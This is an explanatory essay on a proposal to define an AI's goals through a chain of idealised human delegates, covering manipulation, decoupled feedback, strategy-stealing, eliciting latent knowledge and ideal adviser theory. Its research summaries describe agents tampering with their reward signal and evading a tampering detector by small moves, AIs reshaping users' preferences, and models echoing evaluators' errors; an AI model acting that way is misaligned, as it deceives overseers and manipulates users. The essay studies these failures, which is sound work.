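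In a comment on the post, Wei Dai guessed that the future would lose more than half of its potential value because people fail to deliberate correctly. He included cases where people fall for bad ideas and then ask their AIs to make those ideas permanent. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid. Both guesses cover honest mistakes as well as manipulation. If Dai is closer to the truth, many of the Ruths in the average may have gone wrong.

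Solving technical alignment might not prevent this. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a future in which people have aligned their AIs in a narrow sense but aren't philosophically competent enough to stop persuasive technology from damaging how they reflect.

Christiano later suggested that people could decide in advance which influences they want, instead of trying to spot manipulation. Ruth might choose to hear from old friends and scientists and to avoid advertisements. Christiano acknowledged that this may be hard, because people's views develop through contact with others, who are often competing with them.

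### When most possible selves have gone wrong

Christiano and colleagues also give a counterexample to their own defence. Humans are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose slightly different air does no obvious harm at first but slowly drives people mad. By the time it has, life may have changed so much that an observer from today can't tell anything is wrong.

An AI that considers many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them, and that the normal one is an exception. If it averages people's opinions across all of them, it will favour the mad people's verdict.

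Suppose the AI considers 100 mixtures of air, and Ruth has no preference among them beforehand. In 90 of them she goes mad and gives the paperclip future a score of 80. In the other 10 she stays sane and gives it 0. The paperclip future averages 72, so it beats an ordinary future that every Ruth scores at 60. Averaging defeated the marketer, but here it overrules the sane Ruths.

This happens because the mad Ruths agree with one another. If each had a different obsession, no obsession would average more than 0.8, while the ordinary future would average 6 even if only the ten sane Ruths gave it any points.

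No one can tell from the scores alone which Ruths are sane. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for machines that learn from rewards. In one of its examples, a household robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be false, or it may be correct and the reward for baking cakes may be false.

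In their proof, every situation s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. For any such set of rewards, there is an opposite set in which the reward is 1 − R(s). If the signal is corrupt in the right way, the robot sees the same thing in both cases. Let G be the true reward it can expect over t steps in one case and G′ the reward it can expect in the other. Since it behaves the same way in both:

G + G′ = t

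A robot whose expected score over 100 steps is 90 points in one case therefore has an expected score of only 10 in the other, and it can't learn which case it is in. All the positive results in the paper depend on limiting the corruption. For example, the designers may know that the signal is correct in the laboratory and wrong in only a few other places.

### The presumption for familiar conditions

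The repair to the averaging method also adds an outside assumption. Christiano and colleagues would still presume in favour of the average opinion, but a good argument could override it, such as the argument that a certain situation is the most similar to the conditions in which humans have lived. Humans are adapted to normal air, so the AI can prefer the opinions of the Ruths who breathe it without understanding why strange air drives people mad.

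If the AI isn't sure which changes are dangerous, it can protect people from some of them, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly. The authors expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because no intelligent opponent is choosing the atmosphere. They see this as a general problem of rapid technological change, not an alignment problem.

They do not want the AI to trust whatever would have happened by default, because manipulators may already be influencing it. Ruth, for example, sees the advertisement by default. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine a rule of this kind, which judges an AI's actions by the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. They object that the rule gives up any improvement the AI could make to those preferences and can still reward the AI for unwanted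 influence.

Somebody has to judge which familiar conditions matter. For most of history, humans had no writing and often suffered hunger and disease. An AI that wants Ruth to think clearly should keep the air as it is but get rid of malaria. It also has to allow some unfamiliar conditions, because the wisest delegates may live very differently from anyone in the past. A strict presumption against unfamiliar conditions could exclude these delegates, but a loose one could admit people who have slowly gone mad.

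Familiarity does not protect Ruth from the marketer either, since watching an advertisement is normal. The AI therefore needs both methods, and has to work out whether an unusual opinion comes from a trick or from the only conditions in which people can think.

### When the AI could gain by changing people

The AI that runs the procedure may also have a reason to manipulate people. If its score depends on how happy later humans are with the resources it has gained for them, changing what makes them happy may be easier than making money in a competitive economy.

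Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may instead learn to soothe her worries about her health, so that she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

In another of their examples, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 by his original standards, but once he believes the conspiracies, each further step scores 100. An AI that simply adds up these scores will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

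Decoupling, or having people judge worlds they don't live in, is meant to remove this incentive. The judge can question today's AI about what it predicts, as Ruth does when she compares candidates.

Suppose Ruth's AI can either spend thirty years earning money for her or persuade her to be content with very little:

| Who scores the result | Earn money for Ruth | Persuade her to want little |
|---|---|---|
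| The Ruth who lives in that world | 70 | 95 |
| The same outside judge for both worlds | 70 | 15 |

If the AI asks the Ruth in each world, it will choose persuasion. If it asks the outside judge instead, it will earn the money, because making Ruth easier to please doesn't change the judge's opinion. The delegation chain is decoupled in this way because the same final delegate scores every world.

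In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a form of decoupling in a simulated three-dimensional world. They trained AI agents to collect apples and gave them feedback as scores, each represented by the distance between a pair of blocks. An agent could therefore push a block to make its score look better. A decoupled agent chose one action to take and independently chose another to ask about, and it learned only from the feedback on the second.

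| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| From ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| From approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| From approval of an independently chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| From true rewards it could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the tampering detector learned to avoid detection by moving the blocks a little at a time. This is some evidence that it is better to remove the incentive to manipulate people than to try to catch every attempt. A decoupled agent that used another learning method did less well, tampering in 12% of episodes, but still tampered less than a similar agent without decoupling.

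The approval in these experiments came from a program that had already learned from true rewards which actions were good. A human judge would find decoupled feedback harder to give, because they would have to imagine an action's consequences without seeing them.

Uesato and colleagues also proved that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper, but only if tampering affects the feedback on every action equally. Suppose a judge gives honest work 5 points and tampering 3. If tampering adds 10 points to both ratings, honest work still scores higher, 15 to 13. If it adds 10 points only to its own rating, tampering scores higher, 13 to 5. An AI could similarly gain by making people admire its methods if those people later became judges. Decoupling protects a verdict from manipulation of the people in the world being judged, but the judges need separate protection.

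### Judges who want something else

With decoupling, the judge may not want what the inhabitants want. Christiano and colleagues call this a serious complication, but they think the basic idea can probably work.

An example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit shows how bad the mismatch can be. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that judges his life by his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he is miserable.

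A good judge would take Derek's misery into account. But if she relies entirely on what the inhabitants say about their lives, the AI can again raise its score by making them easy to please. This is most likely in a very unfamiliar world, where she may be unable to tell whether people are happy because things have gone well or because somebody has manipulated them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences an AI should serve and found that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every possible version of a person would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. One Ruth who loves paperclips could then block a plan that the other 99 want, whereas averaging would give her only one-hundredth of the vote.

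The delegation chain most resembles another of the eight, in which everything is judged by a single chosen set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the choice leads to good behaviour, but they think choosing well is hard in complex cases.

### What else could the marketer have done?

To average over a hundred Ruths, the AI also has to find a hundred who saw different advertisements. The simple version of the procedure covers only worlds that follow from the AI's own actions, and the marketer will probably show Ruth the same advertisement in all of them. If 99 of the 100 Ruths love paperclips as a result, the paperclip future will average 99 and win.

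Christiano and colleagues therefore want to include worlds in which other agents act differently. The AI would have to predict what Ruth would have come to believe if the marketer had chosen another advertisement. This is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if something had been different.

It isn't clear which alternatives the AI should consider. If the marketer had chosen at random, Ruth would almost certainly have seen something harmless. If the marketer had chosen the second-best advertisement for the same purpose, she would probably still have come to love paperclips. If the marketer had wanted to promote staples, Ruth might have come to love those. Each assumption gives a different group of Ruths and possibly a different average.

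The same difficulty arises when the AI reasons about future copies of itself, because they will also choose between several options.

Even if the right alternatives were clear, the AI might not be able to predict them. An AI as capable as the marketer could work out which advertisements would make Ruth love paperclips. An AI that didn't know the marketer existed couldn't protect her. Christiano and colleagues think the most likely case is in between, where the AI knows that someone may be trying to influence Ruth but can't identify the particular actions that person considered.

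They hope that rough reasoning will then be enough. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that she will lose, even if she doesn't know which moves will beat her. She can also predict that she would do better if her opponent moved at random. Similarly, an AI might predict that the marketer will succeed, and estimate what Ruth would have thought otherwise, without understanding how the advertisement works.

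Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible but far from certain. They say the problem of counterfactuals could well remain open even if someone solves narrow elicitation. They had seen no other alignment approach that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, so they did not know whether existing work on counterfactuals would help.

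## Can anyone act today on what the final delegate would say?

The final delegate does not exist yet and may never exist, so an AI acting today can only predict their verdict. Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI can usually choose well with a few very general predictions. They don't expect any AI to predict the opinions of distant people in detail.

### Acting without knowing the verdict

On their plan, the AI keeps people safe, gains influence that could later serve many different aims, and waits for people to decide how to use it. Suppose Ruth's AI can't tell whether her chain will end with Ines, who would like the planet full of creatures, or with the man who would rather it stayed empty. It can launch the probe tonight, dismantle it, or store it until the judge is ready. In this invented example, storage costs half a point:

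| | Ines | The man who prefers an empty planet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch tonight | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Dismantle the probe | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Keep it ready | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

Keeping the probe ready is best, even though the AI has no idea which judge to expect, because it only has to predict that either judge would want a choice. Christiano and colleagues say much the same about power in general. A reasonably competent AI can tell that future people will be unhappy if they have lost control of their world, whatever else they turn out to want.

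They expect good results if the AI is as clever as the hostile AIs it competes with, meets a minimum standard in reasoning about people, and honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts.

Christiano and colleagues argue that asking a machine to model thousands of people who each appoint the next is less strange than it may seem, because a hostile AI faces a similar problem. To gain power in the distant future, it has to gather resources for later copies of itself, which will gather more for still later copies. An AI that works for people has to do this too, and its only extra work is to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

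This comparison works better for gathering resources than for predicting the verdict. A hostile AI that wants paperclips can assume that its thousandth copy will want them too, but Ruth's AI can't assume that Ines will want what Ruth wants. It can ignore the difference only while it is saving resources.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The plan also assumes that an AI that waits can keep up with one that already knows what it wants. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument in game theory. In some symmetrical games, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

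Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied a related idea to AI. He assumed that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that would give them about as much influence. They could decide later what to do with that influence.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and using the same strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people would keep about 99% of the total influence. Jessica Taylor had already made this kind of argument for games in which players compete for a fixed total.

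The argument can fail when everyone might lose. In an online discussion, a critic described a game between two players, A and B. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of victory and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

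B would press the button, because a 60% chance of victory is worth 1.8 to B and a 50% chance only 1.5. A can foresee this, so it values passing at 1.2. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A has the same moves as B and goes first, but it gives up all its influence because it would rather see B win than risk ruin. People who would rather live under a rival than fight a devastating war are in A's position.

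It may also be easier to gain power in pursuit of some goals than others. It is probably easier to build AIs and institutions that pursue a goal if people can check whether they are achieving it, and easier to organise a large group around a simple goal. The delegation chain has neither advantage. It also needs people to stay alive and sane while they think, whereas an AI that wants paperclips doesn't have to keep anyone alive or sane. In a talk summarised on the EA Forum, Joe Carlsmith argued that even after people solve technical alignment, good values might lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

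Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's 2019 post, thought there was a basic conflict between respecting what people want in the short term and competing well in the long term. People make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans without them. People may also fail to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it.

Christiano replied that he meant wishes like making money and staying in control of it, rather than detailed instructions such as which kind of company to start. He meant these wishes as people would understand them on reflection, because a user may be unable to tell whether they are in control. Serving such wishes makes the AI more competitive, but it also adds to what the AI has to predict. Ruth's AI would have to predict what she would count as control after careful thought, in situations she has never imagined.

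Christiano also conceded that hostile AIs might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value.

### Choices that cannot wait

Keeping an option open is useless if the option is about to disappear. Let p be the probability that the final delegate would favour launching Ruth's probe. Launching is worth G if they would and −L if they wouldn't, never launching is worth 0, and waiting for the verdict costs c. The expected values are:

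Launch tonight: pG − (1 − p)L

Wait, then do as the delegate says: pG − c

If p is 50% and G and L are both 10, launching tonight is worth 0 and waiting is worth 5 − c. The AI should wait if c is less than 5, and it needs only a rough estimate of p to work this out.

Now suppose the planet is moving out of reach and tonight is the last chance to launch, so waiting means never launching, which is worth 0. Launching is worth 1 if p is 55% and −1 if p is 45%. The decision depends entirely on predicting what the final delegate would think of unfamiliar creatures, which is the kind of prediction Christiano and colleagues hoped the AI wouldn't need to make. Doing nothing also carries a risk, because if the creatures' lives would have been good, the loss is permanent.

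Gathering influence can destroy what is in dispute. Suppose strange creatures live on a planet, and a rival AI is mining similar planets for metal. Ruth's AI will kill the creatures if it does the same, but if it leaves them alone, it may fall too far behind to protect anything later. If it mines the planet, it could reach Ines with plenty of resources and then learn from her that the creatures were worth more than anything those resources could provide. Present moral views give little guidance about creatures nobody has met, so the AI can't simply supply the basics and wait.

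### Dai's objections and Christiano's replies

Dai also questioned Christiano about the 2021 proposal. He pointed out that an AI only needs to predict likely futures to seek power, but the chain might lead to a person in a very unlikely world, perhaps one with strange features that make the AI's predictions unreliable.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose each day can go in one of two equally likely ways, and every delegate prefers the better one. The chance that Ruth has twenty good days in a row is about one in a million, and an AI interested only in power would have no reason to study the version of her who did.

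Christiano replied that he wanted delegates who resemble the people who will really exist, partly because it would be harder for an AI to satisfy very alien humans just by deferring to their wishes. He added that the AI would reason about all these people very abstractly and couldn't predict any of their statements in detail.

This answers Dai only if something limits the chain to likely people. In the simple procedure, each delegate picks a favourite from all the worlds the AI is considering, however improbable. A designer could exclude candidates below a certain probability, but that might also exclude the wisest.

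Dai then asked how the AI could get an opinion about today's choice from someone busy with their own life. Ines may spend her days studying pain in fish and never have heard of Ruth's probe. The obvious method, Dai suggested, is to copy her into a virtual environment, explain Ruth's situation and ask. But the copy would know that she wasn't in the real world. Christiano had hoped to avoid this, because he didn't want any delegate to conclude that they must be one of the hypothetical people responsible for working out the AI's goals.

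He answered that Ines only needs to say what she wants for her own future. Suppose she asks for a planet of unfamiliar creatures to study. The AI can predict that it could give her one if it keeps the probe, but not if it dismantles it. It then has a reason to keep the probe tonight, even though Ines has never thought about that decision.

Christiano conceded that this works only if the AI can also back up from worlds where it has served people badly. Even then, the method detects only what people ask for. If Ines would love such a planet but never thinks to ask for one, her answers will give the AI no reason to keep the probe.

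Christiano himself raised the most damaging difficulty, which is that delegates may hide past mistakes to protect their own existence. He said he didn't think the strong form of his plan could work, and he had no clear remedy.

Suppose people would honestly rate the AI's help at 90 if it saved its money and at 20 if it wasted it. Honest ratings give the AI a good reason to save. But if the people in each world recognise that world as theirs and rate it at 95 to protect it, the AI has no reason to save. Its designers could try to restore that reason by measuring how satisfied people really are with their own world, but they would then lose the protection against manipulation that decoupling gives.

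Christiano thought that many other ways of defining values had this problem in a worse form. For example, overseers who score different worlds may score their own much higher than the rest. As far as he could see, proposals that avoided indirect normativity escaped such problems only by being very vague about what "values" meant. This is a fair criticism of the alternatives, but it doesn't solve the problem for the delegation chain.

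### Getting truthful answers

Even the cautious plan depends on narrow elicitation. If the AI can't truthfully report whether people are alive and well in a predicted future, we can't rely on it to keep them safe there.

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Center's *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Proposals won prizes for overcoming the counterexamples the Center had listed so far, and the Center then described further counterexamples to the main prize-winning ideas.

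One idea was that training could penalise sudden changes of answer when the model's internal state has changed only slightly. In the diamond example, suppose the thief raises a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames. The diamond is gone on the last two attempts, so an honest model's answers hardly change between them, but a model that reports what a human would believe suddenly switches from "gone" to "safe".

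The Center replied that a model might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then be a tiny change inside the model but a large change in the world it describes, so an honest model's answers would jump too. Counterexamples like this describe a possible system and aren't evidence that real ones behave this way.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams, which show how the parts of a situation, including the AI's decisions and its reward, affect one another. In one example, an AI reads a weather report and answers questions about it. The report gives temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so the developers can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine.

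Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the AI's best guess. Let o be everything the AI observes and Pr_A a probability according to its own model of the world. The answer y to a question about Y is honest if:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = z | o), for every possible value z

Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers they believe to be true. If they make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, the AI gets the most reward by repeating those mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that every fully capable AI will then give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

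Their impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Let D be the AI's answer and E the evaluator's. Two different goals then earn exactly the same reward in training:

Be right: score 1 if D is the most probable value of Y, and 0 otherwise

Agree with the evaluator: score 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of pieces of code as sound or faulty. An AI trained on those labels could learn either to detect faults or to predict what the engineer would say. The difference appears only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

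The theorem applies to "indifferent" training methods, which, for all the developers know, could produce any of the AIs that perform optimally in training. Such a method may produce an AI that copies the evaluator, so perfect feedback on behaviour can't make honesty certain unless something else about the method favours honest AIs. The theorem does not show that an AI that copies the evaluator is likely, or that nobody can build an honest one.

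The conclusion depends largely on the assumption of indifference, because a method that could produce any optimal AI could obviously produce a bad one. But Friedl and colleagues also make assumptions that favor the developers, namely that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. Elicitation may therefore be harder in practice than their model suggests.

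The theorem's warning applies to Ruth's questions. Her AI could learn from questions about tomorrow's breakfast, where the answers can be checked, but most delegates will never exist, so nobody can check what it reports about them. It might describe the five-thousandth delegate as Ruth would after watching the predicted footage, and her mistakes would then carry over into every later choice.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to encourage better behaviour in a model by telling it during training how reliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, a model checked users' answers to one-digit additions, and a label stated how strongly the evaluator would reward it for agreeing with wrong answers. The researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, which described a strict evaluator. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong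 answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

Harris and colleagues' model learned to use the label well in six of nine training runs. The runs differed only by random variation, but they produced AIs that behaved very differently in a new situation. In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically biased articles. Labels raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the rate had been 82% before this training. They describe both experiments as small tests of the idea.

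Other researchers look inside the model, which gives them information that behaviour alone does not. They train a second model, known as an activation oracle, to answer questions about the first one's internal activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training on such activity. A related method turns the activity directly into text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that this text includes false claims about what the model has read, and that more training doesn't make these claims rarer.

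*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that the hardest case is when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. Such an auditor can start with the answers the oracle is most confident about. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence doesn't predict whether an answer is right and 1 means it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the best methods scored above 0.66 on every oracle tested. That would help Ruth decide what to check first, but it wouldn't help her decide what to believe about a delegate she can't check.

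Asking a model directly can work better than these results might suggest. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of its responses. For the best models, the single answer had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power, but weak models did much worse.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test that catches some false reports. Suppose an AI doctor states a 30% chance of illness for every patient but mostly treats those who turn out to be ill. Its actions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out, so a rational agent that believed those probabilities couldn't have acted this way. An AI can pass this test and still be untruthful, for instance if it acts as though its false reports were true.

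The chain also requires an AI to predict its own behaviour, since Ruth may ask what she would think next week if the AI did one thing now and another later. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted from abstract descriptions how they would behave. Their predictions correlated only weakly with what they did (0.04 to 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and they understated how much harm they would do. *Did you lie?* (2026) found the opposite error in one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which falsely confessed to each of four traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two other models did so in at most 2.5%.

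Training can improve such reports. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes models that learned from a narrow set of examples to give false answers. After training in self-report, they could name the general habit instead of repeating an example, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese. But these models already had the habit, and researchers could check for it, whereas Ruth's AI would have to report what it would do over many years in worlds it will never bring about.

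## Why should the final delegate's verdict bind the first person, or anyone else?

Suppose the AI predicts every link of Ruth's chain correctly and nobody manipulates any of the delegates. The chain ends with Ines, who would like the planet full of creatures. Ruth would still prefer to leave it alone, and she may wonder why she should care what a merely possible person would like.

Ines's verdict could matter in two ways. On an evidence reading, the value of the creatures' lives does not depend on what anyone thinks, and Ines's verdict is evidence of how valuable they are. On a grounding reading, nothing has value apart from people's attitudes, and the inhabited planet is good for Ruth because her final delegate would approve of it.

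### Verdicts that appal the first person

The evidence reading requires a chain that usually gives the right answer. Such a chain can still be useful if it is crude in other ways, such as ending at an arbitrary link. The grounding reading doesn't require accuracy, because there is no independent fact for the verdict to match. But it does require one definite chain, and some explanation of why the person at its end can determine what is good for Ruth.

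A LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote draws a similar contrast between a theory that defines value, which has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, and a method of finding out what is valuable, which only has to be reasonably accurate.

The readings differ most when the verdict is horrifying. Suppose Ruth's final delegate would favour replacing every human being with the creatures, and Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that this would be good. If the chain is right nine times in ten, whichever answer is correct, Bayes's rule gives:

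P(good | chain approves) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

On the evidence reading, Ruth should therefore conclude that the chain has probably gone wrong. The chain would have to be right 999 times in 1,000 for its approval to make her 91% confident that the replacement would be good.

On the grounding reading, she can't reason like this. She can suspect that the AI has predicted the chain badly, but if the prediction is right, she has to either accept that the replacement would be good for her or give up the theory.

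Christiano and colleagues seem closer to treating the verdict as evidence, since their basic hope is that people can trust their future selves to have good judgement. But they also define the AI's goal by what the final delegate likes, and an AI with that goal would act on a horrifying verdict as readily as on a welcome one. The rule doesn't take Ruth's 1% into account, so anyone who treats the verdict only as evidence has a reason to change the rule, perhaps by making the AI stop when no early delegate could accept the verdict.

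The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was once attracted to the idea that people needn't choose between the readings, because they should reflect whether reflection leads to independent truths about value or settles what is valuable. On this view, even if there are truths that reflection can't reach, people have nothing better to try. He later came to doubt that there is any well-defined process of reflection to fall back on.

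### Ideal advisers

The best-developed form of the grounding reading is ideal adviser theory, which holds that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew everything relevant. The theory includes this condition because people can want the wrong thing when they lack a fact, as Fred did when he asked for box A. Loeb (1995) describes such theories as combining the intuitions that a person's good is linked to what motivates them and that informed motivations are better than uninformed ones.

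Full information can also remove desires that a person has good reason to have. A woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no wish to look because she already knows. Peter Railton's 1986 definition deals with this by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In 1989, David Lewis proposed a related account of value in general, based on what people would be disposed to value if they imagined it as fully as possible.

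The delegation chain lacks Railton's correction. Its rule relies on how much the final delegate likes an outcome, which may differ from what that delegate would advise Ruth to want. Ines might like the inhabited planet because she hopes to spend her old age studying it. Asking Ines for advice instead would help, but she would then have to know about Ruth and Ruth's probe, a requirement Christiano hoped to avoid in his exchange with Dai.

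### Can one adviser compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. The post by crazy88 summarises four of his objections, one of which is that there are too many voices. A person's outlook changes over time, so there is a fully informed Ruth for this year and another for next year, and they may give opposite advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh one's preferences against the other's. Using a chain means taking the last voice, but someone still has to decide how long the chain is.

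Two more objections concern experience. Sobel holds that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to live another with an open mind. An adviser comparing such lives would need to live one, forget it, live the next, and remember them all at the end. But she may judge a life differently in memory than she did while living it, and the process might drive her mad. Requiring the adviser to be sane would not help if nobody who resembled Ruth could stay sane through it.

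Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, attacks the same ideal, a "birds-eye" view of all one's possible lives. The philosopher Kurt Norlin (1995) explains her argument in a review. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is different, because it takes a certain sort of person to appreciate either. To appreciate both fully, someone would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

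The delegation chain avoids the amnesia and the madness because nobody in it has to live every life. Ines questions the AI about the creatures instead of becoming one. But if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only from the inside, Ines may be badly wrong about the creatures' lives. On the evidence reading, this makes her verdict less reliable. The problem is worse for the grounding reading, which bases the verdict's authority on her fully understanding the options.

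Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest theory, based on everything a person is capable of knowing. A chain suits that theory well at first, since each delegate knows only a little more than the one before. But the delegates' capacities can grow too, and the final delegate's may be far beyond Ruth's. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations such theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ruth may treasure her friends partly because she has few of them and little time, and a delegate with unlimited time might not see why she cared so much.

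Rosati also doubts that people would care what their advisers want. An adviser needs empathy to understand how rudeness hurts, but if the person she advises has none, that person may not care about her advice. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of himself would choose. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to the related objection that these theories identify people with their present motives and ignore who they hope to become. He treats such personal ideals as part of what motivates people now. This helps Ruth if she hopes to become someone who cares about strange creatures, but otherwise Ines's concern for them remains foreign to her.

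Sobel's remaining objection is that a perfected adviser might think her ordinary self would be better off dead. The adviser could see Ruth's life as Ruth would see her own life after severe brain damage, and misjudge it by comparing it with a much better one. The final delegate judges worlds full of ordinary people, so this mistake could affect all of them.

### Why improve the judge at all?

*Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) raises a more basic objection to the grounding reading. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure their watch is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right and there would be no point in charging it. Enoch argues that people who think attitudes track independent values can likewise explain why they prefer a well-informed person's attitudes. He thinks this explanation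 isn't available to people who think attitudes create value, who should therefore accept the attitudes people actually have, even though this gives terrible answers.

He allows one way to escape the objection, which is to admit that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, deny that there are any, and propose a replacement that keeps as much of the old practice as possible. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that many leading defenders of ideal adviser theories take exactly this position, so the concession is large.

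Sobel also offers a justification that Enoch had not considered: information shows people what they are choosing between. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them clean their palate between flavours and would vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste didn't spoil the first taste. The tester wants the person's preference to be about the ice cream, and she can want this without believing that a best flavour exists apart from anyone's liking.

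This is a good answer to Enoch, and it supports the early part of Ruth's chain, where sleep and breakfast help her as a clean palate helps the taster. It also supports whatever Ines has learned about how the creatures live. But it doesn't support changes in what she cares about, which are more like growing a new tongue, and it may be impossible to separate those changes from what she learned.

### Which improvements count?

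In 2021, Carlsmith published a long critique of the view that people should value whatever an improved version of themselves would value. He was sympathetic to the view, which had been his best guess for a time.

He begins with an imaginary robot that has the instruction "maximise paperclips" stored in one place in its design. Its engineers could make it much cleverer and check that the instruction stayed the same. He thinks human values aren't stored in one place like that. They are mixed up with beliefs, habits and moods, so a process that improves a person can't simply add information and leave their values unchanged. It has to turn the mixture into something coherent, and different processes will produce different results.

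Carlsmith asks which processes count as improvements. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. Or suppose a version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The giant version says this is something like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain its appeal to the present Carlsmith, who could create a world of happy puppies instead. The present Carlsmith isn't sure there is any fact about whether the giant version has seen something precious or has become an alien.

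Carlsmith looks for some way to pick out the right process and finds problems with each:

- **Facts about the world.** Full information doesn't tell anyone how much weight to give a neat principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition.
- **The person's present attitudes.** People are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and this method would also put their present opinions about reflection beyond criticism.
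- **The person's improved attitudes.** This is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select.

Some processes do win the approval of the people they produce, but Carlsmith thinks this is too easy to achieve. Anyone who can brainwash a person into loving paperclips can probably make them grateful for the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of Carlsmith had to approve each step after a thousand years of thought, he would wonder why it should be ten copies rather than a hundred, or a thousand years rather than a billion.

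The result may also be indeterminate, because it could depend on things like the order in which a person reads books. Carlsmith thinks people can tolerate some indeterminacy. Hardly any plausible improved version of him would want to torture cats, so he can be confident that torturing cats would be a mistake even if those versions disagree about much else. Arguably, people also lose nothing by deferring if all the answers are equally good. Lukas Gloor objects that people who already have firm convictions could lose what they are convinced is worth fighting for.

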